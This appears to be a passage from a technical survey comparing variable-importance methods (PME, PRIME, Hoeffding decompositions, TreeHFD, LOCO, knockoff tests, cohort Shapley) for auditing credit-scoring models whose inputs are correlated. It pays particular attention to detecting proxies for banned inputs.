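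Feldman wanted a measure with the exclusion property, under which a predictor with a coefficient of zero has an importance of zero. PMVD has this property, but LMG does not. In a regression of the lender's score on repayment history (X1) and neighbourhood wealth (X2), the coefficient of wealth is zero. LMG still assigns wealth an importance of ρ²/2, while PMVD assigns it zero.

The exclusion property is relative to the list of predictors in the regression. If an analyst leaves out repayment history, the coefficient of wealth becomes ρ and PMVD assigns all of the explained variance to wealth. A regulator who uses such a measure therefore needs the complete list of the model's inputs.

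### How proportional marginal effects work

Herin and colleagues extended Feldman's idea from linear regression to any model with finite output variance. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) start from the total Sobol' index of a set of inputs:

v(A) = E[Var(Y | X−A)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of variance left unexplained when every input outside A is known. If an analyst starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time, v(A) is the variance lost once the inputs in A are gone. Unlike the Shapley rule, most weightings give different shares depending on whether the analyst counts the variance explained as inputs are added or the variance lost as they are removed, so PME has to specify the direction.

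The weight of each removal order is inversely proportional to the product of the losses along the way. An order therefore gets a large weight if its early removals cause small losses, as when dispensable inputs are removed first, while the inputs that can replace them are still present.

Nobody has to list the orders, because a recursive formula gives the same result:

R(∅) = 1

R(A) = v(A) / Σ [ 1 / R(A without j) ]

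PME of input i = R(all inputs) / R(all inputs except i)

The sum runs over the members j of A. For two inputs with total indices T1 and T2, the formula reduces to

PME of X1 = T1 / (T1 + T2)

In the earlier model f(X) = X1 + X1·X2 with independent inputs, the total indices were 100% and 50%, so the PME shares are 67% and 33%. The Shapley effects are 75% and 25%, so the two rules can differ even without correlation. For a linear model of two Gaussian inputs, each with variance 1, the PME shares are proportional to the squared coefficients at any correlation short of a perfect one. For example, the shares for f(X) = X1 + 3·X2 are 10% and 90%.

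An analyst who has estimated the total index of every set of inputs can calculate both PME and Shapley effects without running the model again.

### Inputs with a total index of zero

The formula fails if any set has a total index of zero, because it divides by that index. Herin and colleagues replace every zero with the same small positive number and take the limit as that number approaches zero. The result depends on the largest sets with a total index of zero, meaning the largest groups of inputs that are not needed to determine the model's output. An input that belongs to all of these groups gets a share of zero.

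For f(X) = X1 with |ρ| below 1, only X2 can be dropped without losing information about the output, so X1 receives a share of 1 and X2 a share of 0. At perfect correlation, either input can be dropped, but not both. The droppable groups are then {X1} and {X2}. Neither input belongs to both groups, and by symmetry each receives 1/2. The PME of X2 is 0 at a correlation of 0.999 and jumps to 1/2 at 1, while its Shapley effect rises smoothly to 1/2.

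Herin and colleagues prove that PME is zero exactly for the inputs the output does not depend on, provided that no input is an exact function of the others. Credit files often break this condition. For example, a file may contain debt, income and the ratio of debt to income, while the lender's program ignores the ratio column and divides debt by income itself. Because the ratio column alone determines the score, debt and income are the largest group of inputs that can be left out without losing information about the score. PME therefore gives the whole variance to the column the program ignores and nothing to the two it uses. A lender could also add a column containing the score itself, which would reduce every other share to zero in any model that depends on at least two of its original inputs. An auditor should remove such calculated columns before using PME.

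### Estimation when inputs are almost copies

As two inputs approach perfect correlation, their PME shares can approach many values besides an equal split. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out that if one input's total index shrinks like ε and the other's like ε², the shares approach 1 and 0.

When inputs are almost perfectly correlated, PME is a ratio of small numbers, so small estimation errors can change it substantially. Suppose an auditor of the model f(X) = X1 estimates the total index of X2 at 0.01 instead of 0, and everything else is correct.

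| Correlation | Total index of X1 | Estimated PME of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 83% |

The same error would change the Shapley effect of X2 by only half a percentage point.

At a correlation of 0.99, the two models compared earlier, X1 and 0.30·X1 + 0.71·X2, have nearly the same scores and Shapley effects, but the PME of X2 is 0% in the first and 85% in the second. A regulator looking for a banned input would want to tell these models apart, but PME does so by relying on the few applicants for whom the inputs disagree, which makes it sensitive.

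An auditor who can run the model avoids much of this difficulty. If the auditor holds X1 fixed and draws new values of X2, the score does not change, so the estimated total index of X2 is exactly zero. Herin and colleagues used simulations of this kind on a standard nonlinear test function with an extra input that the function ignores. They varied that input's correlation with one of the real inputs from −0.99 to 0.99, and its PME was always zero. However, an auditor with that much access can already see that changing X2 has no effect, so PME is useful mainly for dividing the variance among the remaining inputs.

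Without such access, the zero is easy to miss. Herin and colleagues also estimated PME from 2,000 records of a simulated robot arm, comparing each record with its nearest neighbours instead of running the model again. The output was the distance from the arm's fixed shoulder to its tip, and the inputs were four segment lengths and four angles, with a correlation of 0.95 between each pair of angles. No input had an estimated PME of zero, which they call reassuring because all eight are involved in calculating the output. But the first angle only swings the whole arm around the shoulder, which can't change the distance, so its true PME is zero. Its estimate was 4.9%, higher than those for two of the lengths.

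In the same test, the longest segment's share was 48% under PME and 35% as a Shapley effect. Herin and colleagues present clearer rankings like this as an advantage of PME. The result for the first angle is a reason for caution, because a clear estimated ranking can still be wrong.

### PRIME and noisy data

Real outcomes contain noise, so some variance remains unexplained even when every input is known, which makes PME harder to estimate. Cho and Joseph designed proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME) for this case. PRIME first selects the inputs that seem to matter, then estimates PME only for those inputs and assigns zero to the rest.

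They motivate the method with the model

Y = X1 + X2 + 0.001·X3

where the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9, and X2 is independent of both. The Shapley effect of X3 is 0.2028, while its PME is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Selecting inputs before applying the Shapley rule would not reliably solve this, because any weak input that survives the selection can still collect credit from a stronger one.

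The selection begins with a linear regression that ranks the inputs. The program then adds inputs one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the unexplained variance, and stops when the gain is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Afterwards, it removes inputs whose loss would make no clear difference. PME requires 1,024 subsets of the inputs when there are ten, but only 32 if the program keeps five.

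Earlier software measured the unexplained variance by comparing the outcomes of records with similar inputs. But those inputs still differ slightly, which accounts for some of the spread among the outcomes. Cho and Joseph fit a flat surface to each group of neighbours and measure the spread around it. They also adjust the estimates so that the unexplained variance never falls as more inputs are removed.

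They prove that PRIME preserves the true PME if the selection keeps every necessary input and there is a unique smallest sufficient set. A set is sufficient if the expected outcome given its inputs is the same as the expected outcome given all inputs. Two identical inputs break the uniqueness condition, because either one could belong to the smallest set. PRIME might keep one copy and give it all the credit, whereas PME on the full list would divide the credit equally between them. The debt-to-income example also breaks the uniqueness condition.

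In the main simulation, five inputs affected the outcome, and each had a proxy that had no effect on it. The table shows the average error when the correlation parameter linking each input to its proxy was 0.9. An error of 0.10 means roughly that a tenth of the importance went to the wrong inputs.

| Records | PRIME | Same estimator, no selection | Earlier PME software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
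| 200 | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.773 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Most of the improvement came from the better estimates, since selection reduced the error only a little further. The earlier software often returned negative shares because its estimates were inconsistent with each other. The simulation also confirmed that the two rules treat proxies differently. At the same correlation, the five proxies should together receive 37% under the Shapley rule and nothing under PME. Using the improved estimator on all ten inputs, Cho and Joseph obtained 38–39% under the Shapley rule and 1–2% under PME.

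Another comparison shows a drawback of PME, which depends more heavily than Shapley on good estimates. With 200 records and a correlation parameter of 0.5, both rules had errors of about 0.09 when they used the improved estimates. When Cho and Joseph replaced the flat surfaces with plain averages over the same neighbours, the Shapley error doubled to 0.18, while the PME error rose to 0.44.

PRIME can also miss inputs. In tests with 20 inputs and proxies correlated at 0.9, it selected all the necessary inputs in 76% of runs, and none of the five rival methods did so in more than half. In tests on three engineering formulas with six to eight inputs, neither PRIME nor any rival found all the inputs in any run. The shares were still fairly accurate because the missing inputs had little influence. That may be enough for an engineer, but a ban on an input applies however small its effect, so a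 regulator can't take a PRIME value of zero as proof that a lender's model doesn't use a banned input.

The method is also currently limited to continuous outcomes, so a regulator could apply it to a table of credit scores but not to a record of who defaulted.

On real data about concrete strength, PRIME ranked age and the water-to-binder ratio highest, which agrees with engineering knowledge. The ratio's median share was 45.5% over 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the records, but its share in the full data was only 38.5%. This is below the range of the middle half of the subsets, 43.8% to 47.8%, so that range did not reflect how much the share could change with more data.

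### Separating interaction from dependence

Averaging over orders combines the effects of the model's formula with those of correlation. The generalised Hoeffding decomposition lets an auditor report them separately. Il Idrissi and colleagues derive four indices from it, three of which appeared earlier: the structural contribution (a term's variance), the correlative contribution (its covariances with other terms) and the dependence effect (the variance of the difference between the oblique and perpendicular projections).

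The fourth index, the pure interaction effect, describes how the model would behave if its inputs were independent. To calculate it, an analyst keeps each input's distribution but removes all dependence between inputs, computes the ordinary Sobol' share of each set of inputs, and multiplies each share by the actual variance of the output.

An example is the model f(X) = X1·X2, where both inputs are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5. The output variance is 1.25.

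| Index | X1 alone | X2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural contribution | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Correlative contribution | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Pure interaction effect | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Dependence effect | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The formula contains only an interaction, so the pure effects assign all the variance to the pair. But when the inputs are correlated, the product tends to be large when either input is far above or below its mean, so the decomposition describes part of the product as a curve in X1 and part as a curve in X2. The pure effects describe the formula, while the structural and correlative contributions describe the scores of the people in the data.

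To calculate pure effects, an auditor needs access to run the model on independently drawn inputs, including combinations that may never occur. A lender can therefore manipulate these effects in the same way as marginal attributions. The other three indices depend only on the inputs that do occur and their scores.

Il Idrissi and colleagues state that the dependence effects are all zero exactly when the inputs are independent, which is true only if the effects must be zero for every possible model. A single model can have zero dependence effects even when some inputs are correlated. This happens, for example, if the model uses only X1, and X2 and X3 are correlated with each other but independent of X1. A regulator who finds no dependence effects in a model therefore can't conclude that the inputs are independent.

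### TreeHFD

Il Idrissi and colleagues left open how to estimate these indices. For models built from decision trees, Bénard's *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) offers a practical method that needs the trees and a sample of records.

TreeHFD works on one tree at a time. It collects all the values at which the tree splits each feature and uses them to divide the input space into a grid. The tree's prediction is constant within each cell, so TreeHFD gives each term one number per cell. It chooses these numbers by least squares, aiming for the terms to add up to the tree's prediction and for each interaction to average to zero once either of its features is known to within a cell. TreeHFD then adds up the terms from all the trees. By default, it includes only terms for single features and pairs of features.

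Bénard proves that the estimates converge on the correct terms for the given trees as the sample grows, if the inputs lie in a bounded box where their density stays above a positive constant. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of records but exponentially with the depth of the trees, so the method best suits boosted models, which usually consist of shallow trees.

In a simulation, Bénard used six Gaussian inputs, all correlated at 0.5, and the function

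sin(2π·X1) + X1·X2 + X3·X4

The true interaction between X1 and X2 has a variance of 0.45, as in the table above. With 5,000 records and a boosted model of 100 trees, TreeHFD estimated this interaction with a mean squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.35 for Tree SHAP's interaction terms. Even so, most of the Tree SHAP terms were closer to the Hoeffding terms than to those implied by marginal or conditional attribution. TreeHFD was less accurate for random forests, with an error of 0.29 for the interaction between X3 and X4.

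On nine real data sets, the terms reproduced the boosted models' predictions with a mean squared error between 0.1% and 3% of the output variance. Interactions should be uncorrelated with their own single-feature terms, and the largest such correlation was 0.07, compared with up to 0.9 for Tree SHAP. These results show that terms for single features and pairs are enough to describe such models, but not that each term is correct, because nobody knows the true terms for real data. The terms are least stable when features are nearly identical, and the simulation did not test correlations above 0.5.

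TreeHFD has no terms for a feature that no tree splits on, however strongly that feature is correlated with the others. Marginal attribution likewise gives such a feature no credit. An auditor who has the trees could see which features are unused without any calculation, so the main benefit of TreeHFD is a set of curves that show how the score changes with each feature or pair.

To rank the terms, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* divides the variance of each term by the variance of the output and drops terms below a threshold. These ratios can be used to filter terms, but they are not shares because they need not sum to 100%. For f(X) = X1 + 3·X2, where the inputs have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5, they are 14% and 129%. An auditor who wants to account for the whole variance must include the covariances, which can make a feature's total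 negative again.

### When a proxy should receive nothing

Cho and Joseph consider it undesirable for a measure to credit a proxy that has no effect of its own. But Herin and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by purpose. They suggest PME for ranking inputs and finding those that an analyst can ignore, and Shapley effects for an overview of all inputs related to the output, including through correlation.

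For a regulator checking whether a lender's model needs neighbourhood wealth, PME is the better choice. It assigns wealth a share of zero in the model f(X) = X1, including in both regions compared earlier, where the Shapley effect changed with the correlation. With PME, extra columns that the model does not use do not reduce the shares of the inputs it does use, as long as those columns are not exact functions of other inputs.

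The same property makes PME unsuitable for detecting unequal outcomes. Suppose a lender leaves race out of its model, and an auditor adds it to the inputs being analysed. Unless the other inputs determine race exactly, its PME is zero, however much the scores differ between racial groups. The lender could truthfully report that zero while refusing most applicants from one group. The Shapley effect of race would be positive if average scores differed between groups, but its size would depend on which other inputs the auditor included.

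The first-order Sobol' index of race does not have this problem, because it measures only how far average scores differ between groups. An auditor could report it alongside the PME to show regulators whether an input is needed to determine the model's scores and how closely the scores follow it.

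## Measures that do not have to add up

A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's scores depend on neighbourhood wealth doesn't need shares that add up to 100%. Several measures and tests address a narrower question about one input or group of inputs and leave part of the variance unassigned. They don't require a rule for sharing credit, but strong correlation between inputs still causes problems.

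### The loss from leaving one input out

LOCO measures how much worse the best prediction becomes without one feature:

LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ−j(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

Here μ(X) is the expected outcome given all the features, and μ−j(X) is the expected outcome given all except j. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that, with squared error, LOCO equals E[Var(μ(X) | X−j)], which is the total Sobol' index of feature j before division by the output variance. If Y is the lender's score rather than the borrower's later behaviour, LOCO describes the lender's model, and an auditor can estimate LOCO from a table of applicants and scores.

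For the model f(X) = X1, LOCO is 1 − ρ² for X1 and 0 for X2. At ρ = 0.9, the value for X1 is 0.19. LOCO attributes the other 81% of the variance to neither input, because either one alone can explain it.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) counts this missing total as a defect and adds that LOCO violates symmetry when features are dependent. The second criticism is mistaken. If two features add the same worth to every set containing neither, dropping either one from the full set loses the same amount, so their LOCO values are equal. LOCO also satisfies the dummy and additivity axioms, so efficiency is the only one of Shapley's four axioms it violates.

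Like the total index, LOCO falls towards zero when a feature has a near-duplicate. At ρ = 0.999 it is only 0.002 for X1, because X2 can replace X1 with almost no loss. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) traces this to refitting the model without the feature. If the analyst instead shuffles X1 among applicants and runs the original model, the mean squared error rises by 2 whatever the correlation between X1 and X2. However, shuffling creates the unrealistic hybrids that Hooker and Mentch warned about.

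Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient, so X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0 unless the two are perfectly correlated. In other models, the result can still depend on correlation. For f(X) = X1², the normalised value for X1 is 2 + 2ρ², which rises from 2 when the inputs are independent to 3.62 at ρ = 0.9.

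An analyst can get a confidence interval for LOCO by dividing the records into blocks and predicting each block's outcomes with two models fitted to the other blocks, one with the feature and one without. The average squared difference between the two predictions estimates LOCO, and the spread of the squared differences gives a standard error. Another method, HulC, does not need a standard error. For a 95% interval, the analyst divides the records into six blocks, computes a separate estimate from each, and reports the range from the lowest to the highest. The range misses the true value only if all six estimates are too high or all six are too low. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

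Both methods have difficulty near zero. LOCO is the average of a square, and its estimates no longer follow a normal distribution when its true value is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore widen the interval on each side by the standard deviation of the outcome divided by the square root of the number of records. With 10,000 applicants and scores with variance 1, this adds 0.01 to each side. At ρ = 0.999, the interval for X1 would include zero, even though X1 is the only input the model uses.

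The fitted predictions can also introduce bias. In a simulation with 21 correlated features, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated normalised LOCO, and that the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely corrected the underestimation, but the simulated outcome was linear, which favoured this method.

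### Imagining that the inputs were independent

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, proposed a measure of how much a feature would matter if it were independent of the others. Let W be the feature of interest and Z the rest. They keep the relationship between the features and the outcome, but replace the joint density of the features with the product

p(w) · p(z)

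This distribution is the closest to the original, by a standard measure of distance, of all those that make W and Z independent. Decorrelated LOCO is LOCO under this distribution, divided by the variance of W. For f(X) = X1, it is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, however strongly X1 and X2 are correlated.

When W and Z are strongly correlated, drawing them separately requires extrapolation, because it produces many combinations for which the auditor has no records, like the hybrids in marginal attribution. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the outcome was 5W plus noise, and another feature was 3W² plus noise. In the simulated data, that feature was near 0 when W was near 0 and near 12 when W was near 2. Separate draws paired W values near 0 with feature values near 12, and the estimates of decorrelated LOCO were far too low.

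Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive than LOCO to ordinary fitting errors. The bias of LOCO is proportional to the square of the error in the fitted predictions, while the bias of the decorrelated version is proportional to the error itself. Halving the error cuts LOCO's bias to a quarter but the decorrelated version's only to a half. A standard correction exists, but it requires the ratio of the product density to the real density, which is hardest to estimate when the correlation is strong. So although the definition of decorrelated LOCO is free of correlation, its estimate is least reliable in the strongly correlated cases that motivated it.

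They suggest two ways to reduce the difficulty. The first assumes a simpler form for the outcome, such as β·W plus a function of Z, so that only β and the variance of W matter. This works if the assumption is true. The second, which they call somewhat ad hoc, discards any feature in Z whose correlation with W exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and computes LOCO with the rest. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, this gives X1 a value of 1, as intended. But when the auditor assesses X2, the same rule discards X1, and X2 receives 0.81 although the model ignores it.

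When features are perfectly correlated, the measure is still defined, but no amount of data from real applicants can determine its value, and any confidence interval would be infinitely long. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this the right result, and prefer it to a Shapley value that divides the credit equally and may make every copy look unimportant. An auditor who can run the model on hybrids can still compute a value, but that value depends on model behaviour the lender is free to choose. If X1 and X2 are always equal, the model 3·X1 − 2·X2 gives every applicant the same score as X1 alone, yet its decorrelated values are 9 and 4 instead of 1 and 0.

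### Testing whether an input adds anything

A regulator checking for a banned input may need only a yes or no answer. A conditional independence test tests the hypothesis that a feature carries no information about Y once the other features are known. If Y is the model's score, this hypothesis is true exactly when the feature's total Sobol' index is zero. For f(X) = X1, it is true for X2, and false for X1 unless X1 and X2 are perfectly correlated. If they are, it is true for both, so a test could lead an auditor to dismiss both.

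One family of tests compares the real feature with an artificial version that is related to the other features in the same way but has no further connection to Y. In conditional permutation, the auditor shuffles the feature only among people whose other features are similar. In the conditional randomisation test, the auditor repeatedly draws new values from the feature's distribution given the other features and records how often an artificial version looks as important as the real one. If the auditor knows that distribution, the false-alarm rate is exact at any sample size. Lenders can estimate the distribution from their many application records, including those of people whose repayment they never observed.

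Knockoffs are artificial copies that satisfy a stricter condition: swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Each feature then gets a statistic W that is positive if the real feature looks more important than its copy. For a feature that adds nothing, the sign of W is a coin toss, so the number of large negative statistics indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false findings at or below q, the auditor selects all features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

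(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 10%, the left side can't be low enough unless at least ten features pass. The method suits a geneticist screening thousands of genes, but it could select nothing from a credit model that relies on eight features.

*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) proposed the conditional predictive impact (CPI), which also works for a single feature or group. The auditor replaces the feature with its knockoff in records the model was not trained on, runs the model again without refitting it, and averages the increase in prediction error. The auditor then uses a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the increase is larger than chance would explain. For small samples, Watson and Wright use a permutation test instead.

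Testing 30 useless features at the 5% level would produce 1.5 false findings on average, so the auditor must also correct for the number of tests. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false finding, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. Watson and Wright used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when they tested 2,609 sets of genes for a link to an aggressive type of breast cancer. They reported 660 sets at a false discovery rate of 5%, which allows for about 33 false ones.

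In Watson and Wright's simulations, each data set had 1,000 records and ten features with correlations of up to 0.5. Conditional predictive impact (CPI) kept false alarms near 5% with linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. A rival measure based on explained variance had false-alarm rates of up to 100% with random forests. But CPI detected little when they fitted a linear model to a nonlinear outcome. They warn that the test can fail if the model or the knockoffs are poor, and cite a proof that no conditional independence test is valid for every distribution.

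*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) adds the objection that when a feature adds nothing, the differences in error can shrink so fast that the t-test's normal approximation fails. It also shows that CPI statistics lack the symmetry that the knockoff threshold requires, so an auditor can't simply combine the two methods. In the paper's own test, the auditor creates two artificial versions of the feature, one predicted from the other features and one predicted from the other features and Y. If the feature adds nothing, Y doesn't help to predict it, and the two versions are equally likely to produce the larger error. This method needs no separate test records, but its guarantee is exact only if the auditor knows both prediction rules, and approximate if the rules are estimated.

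Whether a feature "adds nothing" also depends on how the auditor measures error. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) notes that prediction-based tests usually detect only some kinds of dependence. A test that uses squared error, for example, would miss a feature that makes the size of a lender's losses more variable without changing the average loss. This limitation matters less for audits of a lender's scores, because a score is a fixed function of the inputs, so any dependence affects its expected value.

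A test can fail to detect a feature that the model uses. Suppose an outcome equals X1 plus noise of variance 1, and the auditor has the correct model and perfect knockoffs. For an 80% chance of detecting X1 at the 5% level, CPI needs about 80 records at ρ = 0.9, 630 at ρ = 0.99 and 6,200 at ρ = 0.999. A lender could pass the test by supplying too few records, so a regulator should set the sample size in advance.

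### Treating correlated inputs as one

An auditor can measure correlated features together instead of separating them. If the running example gains an independent input X3 with variance 1, the score becomes X1 + X3 and its variance is 2. At ρ = 0.9, the Shapley rule assigns 0.595 of that 2 to X1 and 0.405 to X2, while LOCO assigns them 0.19 and 0. If the auditor treats X1 and X2 as one player, both methods assign the pair 1 at every correlation.

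The total is stable because X3 is unrelated to the pair. If X3 instead has a correlation of 0.5 with X1, and is related to X2 only through X1, the output variance is 3. LOCO assigns 0.75 to the pair and 0.75 to X3, which leaves half the variance unassigned, so the same problem arises between the groups. Adding X3 to the group solves it again, but a regulator learns nothing from the result that all the inputs together explain all of the score.

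Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, repeatedly adding the remaining feature most correlated with the group, and plotting the group's LOCO at each step. In the two-input example at ρ = 0.9, the plot starts at 0.19 for X1 and at 0 for X2, and both plots jump to 1 when the other input is added. The jumps reveal overlap that a single LOCO value would hide. Only the first point of each plot distinguishes the two inputs, and at ρ = 0.999 those points are 0.002 and 0.

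A lender that chooses the groups can use them to hide an input. It could combine neighbourhood wealth with repayment history, call the group "credit record", and truthfully report that credit record accounts for the scores. Grouping inputs by a correlation threshold instead can merge a protected trait with a legitimate measure. In the LendingClub data described earlier, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. If a rule merged them, a regulator could not examine age, which American credit law protects, separately from length of credit history.

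*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* treats the choice of sensitive groups and the limit on each group's importance as parts of the definition of fairness, and notes that what is acceptable depends on the social context. On that view, the regulator should choose the groups. It could keep protected traits and their suspected proxies separate, and combine other features according to their correlations in data the lender did not select. A refusal notice may need a different grouping from an audit, because its reader needs groups with a clear meaning, such as salary and bonus under "income".

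### Comparing applicants with real people like them

Cohort Shapley keeps the Shapley rule, and its values still add up, but it never runs the model on a hybrid. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) first define when two people are similar on each feature. This can mean having the same answer on a yes/no feature or falling in the same income bracket. The cohort for a set of features is every real person who is similar to the applicant on all of them, and the set's worth is the cohort's average score. As the auditor adds features, the cohort shrinks from the whole population to the people most like the applicant.

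Cohort Shapley needs only a table of people and their scores, and a lender can't alter the results by changing how its program treats impossible inputs. If the auditor has sorted every feature into categories, cohort Shapley is the same as conditional attribution on those categories, so it can also credit features the model doesn't use. Mase and colleagues give the example of a model that returns x1 − 2·x2 and ignores a third yes/no feature. For someone with three "no" values, the third feature receives zero when all eight combinations are equally common, but 2/63 (about 0.03) when one combination never occurs and the other seven are equally common.

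The definition of similarity can change the main reason for a decision. The first applicant in the running example has a repayment history of −1 and a neighbourhood of −1.5, with ρ = 0.9.

| Who counts as similar | Repayment history | Neighbourhood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with almost exactly the same value | −0.325 | −0.675 | −1 |
| People on the same side of the average | −0.48 | −0.40 | −0.885 |

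Narrowing the categories changes the top-ranked feature from repayment history to the neighbourhood. With broad categories, the values explain the average score of the applicant's final cohort rather than the applicant's own score, but with narrow ones, few real people may match the applicant. Mase and colleagues accept that categories can seem arbitrary, but prefer them to estimating the missing features with a second complex model, because anyone can see who is in the comparison.

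The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS did not use race as an input, and the researchers had no access to its code. They used records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, with five features: age, race, gender, number of prior arrests, and whether the charge was a felony. According to *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021), an earlier account of the work, the method identifies how much each person's race worked for or against them.

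A nonzero value for race shows that race was informative about the predictions, but not what COMPAS would have predicted for the same person had they been of another race. COMPAS also used features missing from the Broward County data, and race may have received credit for some of those. Mase and colleagues warn that these data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS. Owen says that cohort Shapley can detect redlining, or denying services to people in certain areas, but can also give false positives, as conditional attribution can.

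Mase and colleagues can also apply the method to the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. This would help a regulator see whether a model overestimates the risk for one group, a more specific concern than whether that group's scores are high.

### Changing an input and running the model again

An auditor with access to the model can often skip importance measures. Mase and colleagues point out that anyone who can compute f can find the effect of changing an input directly, by taking the difference between two outputs. For f(X) = X1, changing X2 never changes the score, while raising X1 by 0.2 raises the score by 0.2. This calculation requires no background data or rule for sharing credit.

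The auditor has to decide which changes to try, and a sensible limit is the range found among people who otherwise resemble the applicant. At ρ = 0.9, people with the first applicant's repayment history live in neighbourhoods with an average wealth of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The auditor could therefore vary neighbourhood wealth by two standard deviations either side of the average, from about −1.8 to 0. At ρ = 0.99 the same rule allows a range about a third as wide, and if the two features are perfect copies it allows no change.

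The auditor can still test outside those limits to find out which of two copies the program reads. If the score changes when only a banned entry changes, the program uses that entry, even if no real applicant has that combination of inputs. But the size of the change may reflect how the program extrapolates rather than how it treats real applicants, so the auditor should report these tests separately from those within the limits. If a test changes debt, the auditor must also recalculate the ratio of debt to income, unless the test is meant to show which column the program reads.

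Changing one input at a time can miss joint effects. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both low debt and few missed payments, and an applicant fails on both. Correcting only one still leads to a refusal, so the auditor has to change both together. A computer can easily test all 435 pairs of 30 features, but the number of combinations grows quickly as they include more features. A finite set of queries can also miss a change between the tested values unless the auditor knows how steeply the output can vary, as in the guarantee by Bilodeau and colleagues.

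Sometimes several changes would each be enough to reverse a decision. An applicant might miss the cut-off by 10 points when any one of five changes would add 11. All five are correct answers to the question of what would have led to approval, but dividing responsibility among them still requires a convention such as the Shapley rule.

A query also can't detect a proxy by itself. For that, the auditor has to compare average scores between groups.

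The table sets out what each method measures, what access it requires and what happens when two inputs are almost identical.

| Method | Question | Access needed | Near-duplicate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | How much accuracy would the best prediction lose without this input? | Table of inputs and scores | Each copy scores near zero. |
| Decorrelated LOCO | How much would the input matter if it were independent of the others? | Table of inputs and scores, or the model | The true value can stay the same, but estimates from a table become unreliable. |
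| Conditional independence test with an artificial feature | Does the input add any information about the score? | Table of inputs and scores, and a good estimate of how the inputs are related; CPI also needs a predictive model | Detection takes many more records. |
| Grouped attribution | How much do these inputs contribute together? | Same as for the measure applied to the group | The total is stable if the group contains all the copies and is independent of the rest. |
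| Cohort Shapley | How does each known feature change the average score of similar people? | Table of inputs and scores | Copies share the credit, including copies that the model ignores. |
| Direct query | What happens to the score if this entry changes? | The model | Realistic changes become very small; larger ones show which copy the program reads. |
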